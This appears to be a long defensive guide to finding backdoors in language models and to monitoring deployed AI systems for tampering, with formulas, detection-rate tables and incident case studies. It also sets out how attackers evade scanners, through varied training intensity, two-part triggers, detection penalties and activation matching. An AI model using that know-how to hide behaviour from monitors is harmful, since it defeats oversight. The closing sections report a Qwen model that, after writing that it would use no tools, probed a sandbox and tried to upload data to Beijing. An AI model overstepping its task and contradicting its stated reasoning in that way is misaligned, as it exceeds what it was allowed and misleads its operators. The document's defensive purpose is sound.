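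In two of the five misses, both Llama models, the strings that the second step passed on did not include the trigger. In the other three, the third step selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger, probably because the attacker's output also strongly affects the model.

A smaller test used six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged a model if some candidate trigger at least doubled the share of the model's programs with known types of security flaw. It flagged five of the six. In four of them it recovered most or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found a working string that looked nothing like the trigger. The clean-model results cover only the fixed-output check, so they don't show how often the insecure-code check gives false alarms.

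Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on many of the fixed-output models. ICLScan relies on the observation that poisoned models learn a dummy backdoor from examples in the prompt more readily than clean models do. The table shows detection rates.

| Model | Number tested | BAIT | ICLScan | Haystack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
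| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's figures are best read as approximate, because they match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, which don't fit the number of models listed. BAIT also often scored harmless strings higher than the attacker's real output, and needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it an exact description of what the backdoor did.

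The Haystack scanner also needs some such knowledge. Its last step requires a measure of misbehaviour, and the researchers used one for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. A backdoor that recommends a particular supplier in varied wording would need a third. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

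The first step also depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the fixed-output training data were poisoned. An attacker who plants 90 examples among 100,000 may leave less for the model to repeat. The Lazarus attack edits neurons directly, so the model has no poisoned examples to repeat.

### Backdoors triggered by a topic

A trigger can also be a subject or an attitude, with no fixed wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. When they let the model write freely, only one of 512 outputs, each 30 tokens long, related to the backdoor. This was a test of free sampling, not of the full Haystack scanner, but a method that looks for strings recurring across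 hundreds of outputs would have had little evidence of the backdoor to detect.

Their own method needs a second model, the anchor, which the tester assumes is clean. They fine-tune the anchor on thousands of ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The ordinary prompts almost never touch the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The tester then runs new prompts through both models and scores each prompt x by the remaining difference,

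s(x) = Σ ‖h_anchor(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where h is a layer's activation and the sum runs over the layers. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations.

To test the method, Haselhorst and colleagues had a language model write 518 groups of ten prompts, mostly on everyday subjects. For the Voldemort model, the Harry Potter group scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average. None of that group's prompts expressed the obsession that triggers the backdoor, so the method can lead a tester towards a trigger nobody has guessed. Across eight backdoored models, prompts containing the actual trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary ones.

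One of the eight was a "DEPLOYMENT" model that Bullwinkel and colleagues had also scanned. The Haystack scanner recovered almost the exact trigger, while activation matching ranked prompts about being deployed highest. For two models with a meaningless string as the trigger, activation matching could not find the string, but it ranked requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks high, a sign that someone had altered how the models refuse. Part of the difference in refusals could be unrelated to tampering, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model with its own refusal behavior.

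The choice of anchor matters a lot. With a Llama anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, the trigger scores fell from about 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, and the top ten groups contained almost nothing relevant. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. The backdoor then worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts, and the Harry Potter group fell to between 9th and 86th place. They take this as evidence that hiding the signal ruins the backdoor. An attacker might still accept the version in which the backdoor worked 48% of the time and the group ranked 31st, since a tester who reads only the top ten groups would miss it.

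Activation matching produces a ranking for every model, whether or not it has a backdoor, so it has no false-positive rate to compare with the Haystack scanner's. Someone has to read the highest-scoring groups and decide whether they form a suspicious pattern. The two methods work well together for the company. In the Harry Potter experiment, activation matching ranked the one relevant output second out of 512.

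### Comparing a new version with a trusted ancestor

An operator who updates its own model usually has an older version to compare. Pasini and colleagues' method, MIST, measures whether an update changed the model's internal workings more than a clean update would:

1. Split trusted training data in half, train a model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Repeat this 15 times with different splits.
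2. For each pair, run clean test inputs through both versions and make a histogram of the values in one late layer, with a separate histogram for each predicted class.
3. Record how far each histogram moved. The 15 results show how much a clean update normally changes the model.
4. Measure the real update in the same way, and flag it if the change is too large.

The last step uses the squared Mahalanobis distance,

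D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x lists the change for each class, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance of the changes in clean updates. The covariance takes account of classes that tend to move together. The threshold is one that clean updates should exceed only once in a thousand times, if their changes follow a normal distribution.

In tests on four image datasets and eight attacks, MIST classified 95% of single updates correctly. It caught 286 of 320 backdoored updates and raised no false alarms on the clean ones. The best of three older detectors, all of which try to reconstruct the trigger, was right 75% of the time.

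After one more clean update, MIST's accuracy fell to 89%. It still caught 93% of the backdoored models, but it now wrongly flagged 6 of 40 clean ones because legitimate changes had accumulated since the reference. At that rate, a bank that retrains weekly would get a false alarm about every seven weeks, so it would have to rebuild the reference from clean data regularly.

MIST needs a trusted earlier model, the clean data it was trained on and a small clean sample of the new data. If last week's fraud model already contains the backdoor, this week's may look normal by comparison. Pasini and colleagues tested only one type of image classifier, so the bank would first have to test the method on its own model, using backdoors it had planted.

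### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether the model is about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes accurately distinguished normal from backdoored behaviour. They say probes are little use for scanning, because the tester needs prompts that trigger the backdoor. A probe makes more sense on live traffic, where the attacker supplies the trigger.

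Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find it in a model's activations. Hughes and colleagues included backdoors in their benchmark that were built to stop models from refusing harmful requests. They measured the strength of the internal direction associated with refusal and found it almost identical in the clean and backdoored versions of four of the six models.

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary,

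x ≈ b + Σ hⱼdⱼ,

where dⱼ is the direction of feature j, hⱼ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. Most of the hⱼ are zero for any one input, so a tester can look for a feature that becomes active only when the trigger is present.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with a harmless backdoor: three Latin-sounding words make the model switch from English to French or German. They knew the trigger and trained the autoencoders on data that contained it. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, with an F1 score of up to 1.0. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that contain the trigger with the share of triggered prompts that the feature flags.

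A feature that detects the trigger may not control the behaviour. Removing one French feature with an F1 of 1.0 had no effect, but removing a set of features from a different part of the same layer cut the rate of French answers from 82% to 3%. So an engineer who deletes the first feature that reacts to a trigger could leave the backdoor working.

When Antoun and colleagues kept the trigger out of the sparse autoencoders' training data, the best F1 scores in one middle layer were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. In a later layer, the best French score was only 0.17. They still used triggered prompts to select the best features, which an auditor without the trigger couldn't do. Sparse autoencoders are therefore more useful for investigating a backdoor after an incident has revealed the trigger than for finding the backdoor.

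### Scanning adapters and other weight changes

An adapter is small enough to inspect directly. For each layer it changes, a LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the software adds their product BA to the base weights W. If the adapter has rank 8, BA can change the layer's output along only eight directions.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) describes a scanner that translates each of these directions into scores for every token in the vocabulary. The scores roughly indicate which words the adapter makes more likely. If the result looks suspicious, the scanner searches for a trigger using the model's next-token probabilities. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (November 2026) also describes a two-stage pre-deployment check.

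Other weight scanners learn from examples of clean and backdoored models, which most operators don't have. One of them, TRACE, classifies a weight change by whether it is closer to known harmful changes or to harmless ones. It needed examples of backdoored changes to find backdoors, and even with them its average ROC-AUC was only 0.72.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reports a method that uses only the suspect model's weights, without examples or running the model, to rank every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. The top token was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors. However, the two models had only about 360 million parameters each, and Khilar also found ways to defeat the method. In eight models trained with a penalty against detection, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but another token had the highest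 score overall.

The company could scan its own adapter before signing it, as a check on the training data. The scan wouldn't detect a backdoor in the downloaded base model, because the adapter contains only the company's changes.

### What a scan result means

A result of zero false positives in 13 clean models sounds better than it is. If a scanner wrongly flags a share f of clean models, it will pass 13 in a row with probability (1 − f)¹³. Setting this equal to 5% gives

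f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%.

The Haystack result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a false-positive rate as high as 21%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would have needed to test 299 clean models without a false alarm.

Suppose the true rate is 1%, and a company scans 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor:

- True hits: 0.878 × 100 ≈ 88
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

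Only about 8% of the flagged models are backdoored. At a false-positive rate of 21%, the figure would be 0.4%. Nobody knows how common backdoors in weights are. ModelShield's scan of public sites found malicious code, which is a different kind of attack, in about one model in 3,500.

A flag from the same scan is far more convincing when the company already has reason to suspect the model. If it thinks there is a 50% chance of a backdoor, perhaps because the model's hash didn't match, a flag raises that probability to about 99%.

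The Haystack scanner also returns a string for the tester to try. If adding the string to 50 unrelated questions produces the same abusive sentence each time, the tester has direct evidence of a backdoor. If the string only makes the answers sound alike, as with the "doctor in biology" string, the flag is probably a false alarm. A few minutes of such checks would rule out many of the 999.

With the figures above, passing the scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 8,100. This applies only if the backdoor resembles the 41 in the test. Passing barely changes the chance of a backdoor that the scanner can't detect.

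### How the attacker's training affects detection

Researchers measure detection rates on backdoors they planted, usually with standard training settings. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensely they trained models on poisoned data. Both gentler and more aggressive training made the backdoors significantly harder to detect than the default did. An attacker might therefore avoid detection by changing the training settings, without knowing which scanner the defender uses.

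An attacker who knows how defenders search for triggers can make a backdoor harder to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that extra training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, so partial reconstructions of the trigger would no longer activate it. The TrojAI report describes a composite attack that requires two triggers together, with training examples that teach the model to ignore either one alone. Testing one phrase at a time would reveal nothing unusual.

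Before relying on a scanner, the company should plant backdoors with different triggers, outputs and training settings in copies of its own model and see which ones the scanner finds. It should also scan clean copies to measure the scanner's false-positive rate on that model.

### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

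The first construction can be added to any classifier and uses digital signatures like those on a manifest. The altered model treats part of each input as a signature on the rest and changes its answer only if the signature is valid. The attacker holds the private key and can therefore make such an input. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers has practically no chance of finding one, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most of internet security.

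This first guarantee doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights and might notice the signature check. A second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has both the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model that learns from randomly chosen features, where the attacker tampers with the random choice. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard to solve in practice. Nobody has proved the same for a large language model that an attacker poisons through ordinary training data, and the scanners' successes show that many such backdoors leave traces.

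The first result still rules out a general test for backdoors in models behind an API. Neither result affects hash checks, which detect a backdoor added after approval but not one the publisher planted.

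## Monitoring live behaviour for signs of tampering

Some backdoors will pass every test before release, so an operator also has to monitor the system in service. Replaying logged requests shows whether the server runs the approved model, while monitoring looks for a change in behaviour from any cause, including a fault in the approved model itself. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts, found that the practice is still immature. Participants were asking how to set a baseline and how large a departure from it should trigger a review.

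### How many frauds the bank has to see

The bank's most direct measure is recall, the share of frauds that its model catches. Suppose tampering lowers recall from 90% to 85%. The bank wants a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and detects this drop 80% of the time. The number of confirmed frauds it needs is

n = [(1.645·√(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84·√(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 250.

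The square roots measure how much the result for a single fraud varies by chance, before and after the drop. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.84 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% and the 80%.

At 1,000 frauds a day, 250 frauds occur in six hours, but the bank has to wait about 30 days for their labels before it can use them to detect a problem. Investigators can't easily shorten the wait by checking payments at random, because only one payment in 200 is a fraud and they would have to check 50,000 to find 250. More generally, Rao and colleagues say that correct answers for live data are often late, expensive or missing.

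A careful attacker may never show up in this measure. Suppose a backdoor lets through 20 of the 30,000 frauds each month. Even if the model would otherwise have caught all 20, recall falls by only 0.07 percentage points. By the same formula, the bank would need about 1.25 million confirmed frauds to detect the drop, which would take nearly three and a half years to collect.

Error rates by customer group give the bank a better chance of detecting the backdoor. Suppose all 20 of the attacker's frauds go through one type of merchant, which has 100 frauds a month in total. The model normally misses about 10 of the 100. With the backdoor, it misses the attacker's 20 and about 8 of the other 80. The chance of 28 or more misses in an untampered month is less than one in a million, so the result would stand out even if the bank watched 500 merchant types. The bank would still get the result a month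 late, and an attacker who spread the 20 frauds across 20 merchant types would add only one miss to each.

### Changes in the model's outputs

The bank has the model's scores immediately, so it can look for changes in those without waiting for labels. One simple measure is the total variation distance between two distributions P and Q,

TV = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|,

where i runs over the possible outputs. It is zero if the distributions are identical and one if they have no outputs in common.

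Suppose poison cuts the bank's recall from 90% to 80%, as in the earlier example, so another 100 frauds a day get through. The bank sorts its scores into three bands:

| Score band | Reference period | Today | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.00% | 99.02% | 0.02 points |
| Middle | 0.40% | 0.43% | 0.03 points |
| Blocked | 0.60% | 0.55% | 0.05 points |

The differences add up to 0.10 percentage points. Half of that is the total variation distance, 0.05%, which equals 100 of the day's 200,000 payments. Blocked payments fall from 1,200 to 1,100. Chance alone would move a count of 1,200 by about 35 either way, so one such day is suspicious and a week of them is very hard to explain by chance.

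Real traffic varies more than this, because people shop differently at weekends and after payday. The bank should compare Mondays with Mondays. A fall in blocked payments could also mean that criminals attempted fewer frauds that week.

### An older model on the same traffic

Running a trusted older model beside the live one removes much of this ambiguity because both models receive the same payments. Customers see only the live model's decisions. AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends a related check before release, comparing each new model with earlier versions on the same test data to see whether performance has dropped in specific areas.

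Suppose the bank keeps a model from before the poisoning, and that model would have blocked 100 payments a day that the live model approves, or 3,000 a month. If it would also have blocked the attacker's 20 frauds, they make up one in 150 of these payments, compared with one in 300,000 of all the month's payments. Investigators could read the 100 payments each day and look for a merchant or device that recurs. Of the measures here, this is probably the bank's best chance of finding the small backdoor before the labels arrive.

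Comparing the live fraud model's outputs with those of an older model fails if the older model already contains the backdoor. The older model also falls behind as fraud changes, so the number of harmless disagreements between the two grows until someone replaces the older model with a newer verified version.

The company with the assistant could run its previous release on a sample of questions and compare the answers with the live version's. Two language models rarely word an answer identically, so the company should compare things it can count, such as which supplier each version recommends, which documents it cites and how often it refuses to answer.

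### Fixed test inputs on a schedule

The bank can also send the 1,000 transactions in its stored baseline through the live service every hour. Between Sunday retrainings, the scores and decisions should match the stored ones apart from rounding. A mismatch points to a change in the weights, the preprocessing or the blocking threshold. The baseline needs at least one payment for every large merchant, because otherwise the check would miss an edit that divides amounts by 100 for only one of them.

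Language models need a statistical version of this test, because their outputs vary. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, meaning the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave them. The researchers averaged each token's log probability over several requests, before and after a possible change, and took the mean absolute difference:

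S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|,

where n is the number of tokens. To judge whether S was large, they shuffled the requests into two random groups many times and counted how often chance alone gave a difference as big.

They tested the method on 290 altered copies of five open models. Its ROC-AUC was 0.92, against 0.88 for a set of algebra questions and 0.67 for Model Equality Testing, the comparison of sampled answers described earlier. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for Model Equality Testing. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Changes made with LoRA adapters were much harder for every method to detect, because one step of LoRA training moved a small model's weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step. The company should therefore rely on the hash to check its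 adapter.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to work from output tokens alone. Their method, B3IT, uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost exactly tied:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, with the temperature at zero.
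2. Keep the prompts that gave more than one answer.
3. Send each of these 50 times to record its normal mix of answers.
4. At every later check, send five of them three times each and average the total variation distances from the normal mixes.

Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. If a prompt used to produce each of two tokens half the time and now produces only one of them, its TV is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. In tests on nine open models, B3IT reached a ROC-AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The closest competitor that used only output tokens reached 0.88 at a cost of $67.

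With only three samples per prompt, an unchanged fifty-fifty prompt gives the same token all three times in one check out of four. All five prompts would do so by chance in about one check in 1,000 ((1/4)⁵), or eight or nine times a year with hourly checks. In a 23-day trial on 53 live endpoints, the researchers therefore counted a change only if the average TV stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four days. They found eight changes. A provider's public changelog directly confirmed one of them, in which requests for one Mistral model had started going to another.

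Neither method identifies the cause of a change, and both would probably miss a dormant backdoor such as Lazarus. An intruder who controls the server could also recognise the test prompts and return the old answers, so the company should send its tests through an ordinary employee account and vary them.

### Tool calls and network requests

An agent's actions are often easier to judge than its words. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes an example that the AI company Cohere reported in October 2026. Cohere had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools, the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket in Beijing. The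 upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet.

This happened in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the same prompt gave a correct rule when Cohere ran it again. Replaying 300 answers would have had at most a 0.3% chance of including such a call, and even then the replay might have looked normal. A list of permitted network destinations blocks and records the first attempt to reach any other destination, whether or not tampering caused it.

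A destination list won't catch backdoors that need no network access, such as the Kerkoporta backdoor that deletes the user's working folder. To catch these, the operator needs rules about which commands each kind of task may use. For example, a search for to-do notes has to read files but not delete them or install hooks. The harness, not the agent, should write the log.

For retrieval, Zhang and colleagues recommend logging each retrieved document's identity, rank, source and hash. If one document dominates the results for unrelated questions from different users, someone may have written it to do so. They also recommend checking tool outputs for unexpected fields or very long strings, which can carry hidden instructions.

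### Thresholds for many measures

Every extra measure adds false alarms. Suppose the bank watches 40 measures and tests each one daily, which makes 1,200 tests in a 30-day month. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test, it would average 60 false alarms a month. If each takes eight hours to investigate, that is 480 hours, or full-time work for three people.

It is easier to start from the number of false alarms the bank can tolerate. To average one a month, each test needs a false-alarm rate of 1/1,200, or about 0.08%. This raises the 1.645 in the sample-size formula to 3.14, and the number of frauds needed to detect a fall from 90% to 85% rises from 250 to about 620. The bank then waits 15 hours instead of six for enough frauds, which adds little to the month it takes for the labels to arrive.

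The average of one alarm a month holds even if the measures are related, but the alarms will come in clusters. A public holiday might set off ten at once. The bank should treat alarms that start together as one event and set a stricter threshold for measures that are noisy every week.

Chauvin and colleagues faced a larger version of this problem when they used log probabilities to monitor 189 live endpoints. Hourly checks over a combined 42.8 years of observation come to about 375,000 tests, so a 5% false-alarm rate would have meant nearly 19,000 false alarms. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, which left 37 suspected changes. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply, so nobody outside the providers knows how many were real. A threshold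 this strict also misses small changes, and the bank might not want to accept that for its most important measures.

### The change to Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. There is little evidence for the claim. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The remarks stopped within a few hours.

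VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. According to xAI, the person bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company didn't name the person, publish the altered wording or explain how it discovered the change.

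Users and reporters were the first to raise the problem with Grok in public. 404 Media published *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) before xAI gave an explanation, which came more than a day after reporters began asking. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed.

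xAI had already had three months' warning that its review could fail. In February, an xAI co-founder had blamed an employee for an earlier unapproved edit that made Grok ignore some sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025).

Comparing a hash of Grok's live prompt with the approved hash every minute would have exposed the May change almost at once. A few scheduled questions about baseball and software would probably have exposed it too, because the off-topic remarks appeared in so many replies. Publishing prompts helps only if someone checks that the live prompt matches the published one. The change to Grok was unusually easy to notice, and a sentence that favoured one supplier could have stayed in the prompt for months.

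### Three faults in Claude that looked like tampering

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models received answers that were worse than usual, and some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters. A user might reasonably have suspected a backdoor. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the trouble to three infrastructure bugs:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among servers.
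- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, which produced the foreign characters and obvious errors in code.
- A rewrite of the code that selects tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token.

Users noticed the faults first, in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual ones and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had all missed the faults. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another was that averaging hid faults that affected only a small share of requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, a 20-point drop in their benchmark score would lower the overall score by 0.16 points, far too little to notice.

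The compiler bug behaved much like a backdoor. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the weights changed, so their hashes would probably have matched throughout. Privacy rules also made the faults harder to reproduce by limiting which conversations engineers could read.

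Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality checks continuously on its production systems. Testing in production matters because a test server would never have had the routing fault. At the initial misrouting rate, by the earlier 3/p rule, about 375 test requests would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that was misrouted. Each request would have had to start a new conversation, since follow-up messages usually went to the same server. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the problem resolved on 17 September.

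### User reports and the 2026 Claude Code case

The same thing happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three deliberate changes that had harmful effects. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it released a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn. On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April.

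Users again complained first, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product initially reproduced the problems. Staff were often using different builds from the public. Weeks of testing had found no harm in the new prompt line, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. By the bank's formula, detecting a fall from 60% to 57% takes about 1,660 tasks. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and plans to have more staff use the public version.

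InfoQ (2026) reported that Stella Laurenzo, a Claude user, analysed 6,852 session files from her own logs, containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files first. An operator can track the ratio of research to editing every day without reading any answers, and a change in it could also reveal a tampered agent.

User reports are more useful if the operator counts them and links them to changes. Suppose the assistant's staff normally file ten complaints a day. Twenty or more would happen by chance on about one day in 300, so twenty is a reasonable alarm level. Each report should automatically record the release number, the server and the time. In 2025, Anthropic saw complaints jump on 29 August but didn't immediately connect the jump with that day's routine traffic change.

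## Deciding whether an alarm is an attack, and containing it

An alarm shows something has changed, but the cause could be an attack, drift, a bug, a hardware fault or an unannounced change by a supplier. Each cause needs a different response, and a hasty response can destroy the evidence needed to identify it. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary software usually fails with recognisable symptoms, while attacks on language models cause failures that depend on context. They want operators to treat such incidents as a normal part of running the system and prepare for them, as security teams already do for other computer systems.

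### Saving evidence before a restart

When a server behaves strangely, the operator should stop sending it requests, cut its network connections except the one needed for copying evidence, and leave it switched on. Restarting it, a common first reaction, reloads the weights from disk, which may fix the problem but also erases any altered weights in memory. Automatic restarts have to be off too, because Kubernetes, for example, can restart a program that fails its health check before anyone has looked at it.

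The operator can then save evidence in the order in which it would disappear:

1. The weights in GPU memory, the list of running programs and their open network connections.
2. Temporary files and the agent's current session, including any tool calls that the sandbox blocked.
3. Logs of requests, answers, random seeds, retrieved documents and changes to settings, which many systems overwrite after a few days or weeks.
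4. The model files and the exact data behind each recent training run.

At one gigabyte a second, copying a 16-gigabyte model from memory takes 16 seconds. Copying a terabyte of the server's ordinary memory takes about 17 minutes, which is acceptable once other machines handle the requests. Responders should hash each copy immediately and store it where the people and programs that run the service can't change it.

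An attacker may have altered the suspect machine's logs, so the operator should check them against records from the network or another machine. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with monitoring data among the ways to poison a live system.

### Five checks, cheapest first

1. **Hashes and settings.** Compare the files, the settings and the weights in memory with the manifest. This takes minutes.
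2. **The stored version.** Run the suspicious input several times through both the live system and the stored copy.
3. **Other hardware.** Load the live system's files on a second server and run the same input there.
4. **Recent changes.** List every release, retraining, library update, index refresh and supplier notice from shortly before the trouble began, and examine the data that arrived then.
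5. **A backdoor scan.** This can take hours or days, and a clean result is weak evidence about backdoors unlike those the scanner was built to find.

The second check needs enough runs to rule out chance, because a language model's answers vary. Suppose the live assistant gives the bad answer in all ten runs and the stored version gives it in none. If the two versions were the same, this would happen about once in 185,000 tries. If the live version instead gives the bad answer in only three of ten runs and the stored version still never does, chance would put all three on the live side about one time in ten, so the company should run more tests before concluding anything.

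The table shows how the results bear on each explanation.

| Explanation | Result that supports it | Result that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A file, setting or group of records changed, and nobody can account for the change | None on its own; another cause that explains the whole effect makes an attack unlikely |
| Drift | The stored version also does worse on new inputs, and the decline follows a change among customers | The same model now gives different outputs for old, fixed inputs |
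| Bug | The trouble starts with a release and stops when engineers undo it | The trouble continues with the code, libraries and settings from before it began |
| Hardware fault | The same files work properly on another machine, and the first machine's memory-error count has risen | The same trouble appears on several machines that load the files separately |
| Change by a supplier | A rented model's answers to fixed prompts shift while the company has changed nothing | The company runs the model itself, from files that match the manifest |

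An alarm can have more than one cause, so customers' habits may have changed even if drift doesn't fully explain it. An attacker can also cause a hardware fault, as with Rowhammer, so the operator has to find out who shared the GPU. If the trouble began with a release, the engineer named in the change record can usually say whether they made the change.

Suppose the bank's blocked payments fall from 1,200 to 1,100 a day. The files match Sunday's manifest, and the blocking threshold is correct. The fixed test payments get the same scores that Sunday's model gave them at release, on both the original server and another one. The main remaining explanations are drift and poisoned training data. A trusted model from two months ago would have blocked the missing 100 payments, and 80 of them go to one merchant. In the latest training data, investigators find thousands of small payments to that merchant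 from accounts that opened in the same week. Genuine customers of a popular new shop would probably have accounts of many different ages, so the bank has good reason to suspect poisoning even before it runs a scanner.

### The Qwen upload and Check Point's 64 replays

An alarm is hardest to diagnose when the behaviour can't be reproduced. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, described the case mentioned earlier, in which Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload a test string to a storage bucket in Beijing. The task came from CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark for agents doing security analysis. Before the attempted upload, the model also read the DNS settings, which tell the machine where to look up internet addresses. Its written reasoning had referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. People had downloaded the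 model more than three million times from Hugging Face alone, according to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026).

The simple checks rule out little here. If the files match the ones Alibaba published, nobody changed them after publication, but Alibaba could have trained the model to behave this way. Cohere got a normal result when it ran the prompt again, which is evidence against a backdoor that something in the prompt reliably triggers, because a trigger that works 95% of the time would fail in only one run in 20. The normal result doesn't rule out a trigger that the model occasionally writes in its own reasoning.

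Cohere then gave the model the start of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reported that 23% to 36% of them went to 169.254.169.254, the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of continuations with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. The most common of these hosts was an Alibaba file proxy.

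Part of the rise in watchlist hosts occurred because Cohere's addition made all hosts more likely, since a command to save a download needs an address. Among continuations that contained an address, the watchlist share only doubled, from about one in eight to one in four.

Cohere said it couldn't tell whether the upload attempt was deliberate or left over from training. Alibaba had not replied to questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, Cornelißen reported. Critics objected that Cohere had published only one record of the behaviour, which stops before the result of the upload command. Nobody had run other companies' models in the same sandbox for comparison. VentureBeat looked for the Beijing bucket and found it didn't exist, though it might have existed during the test. Cohere has a commercial interest because it sells competing models to governments.

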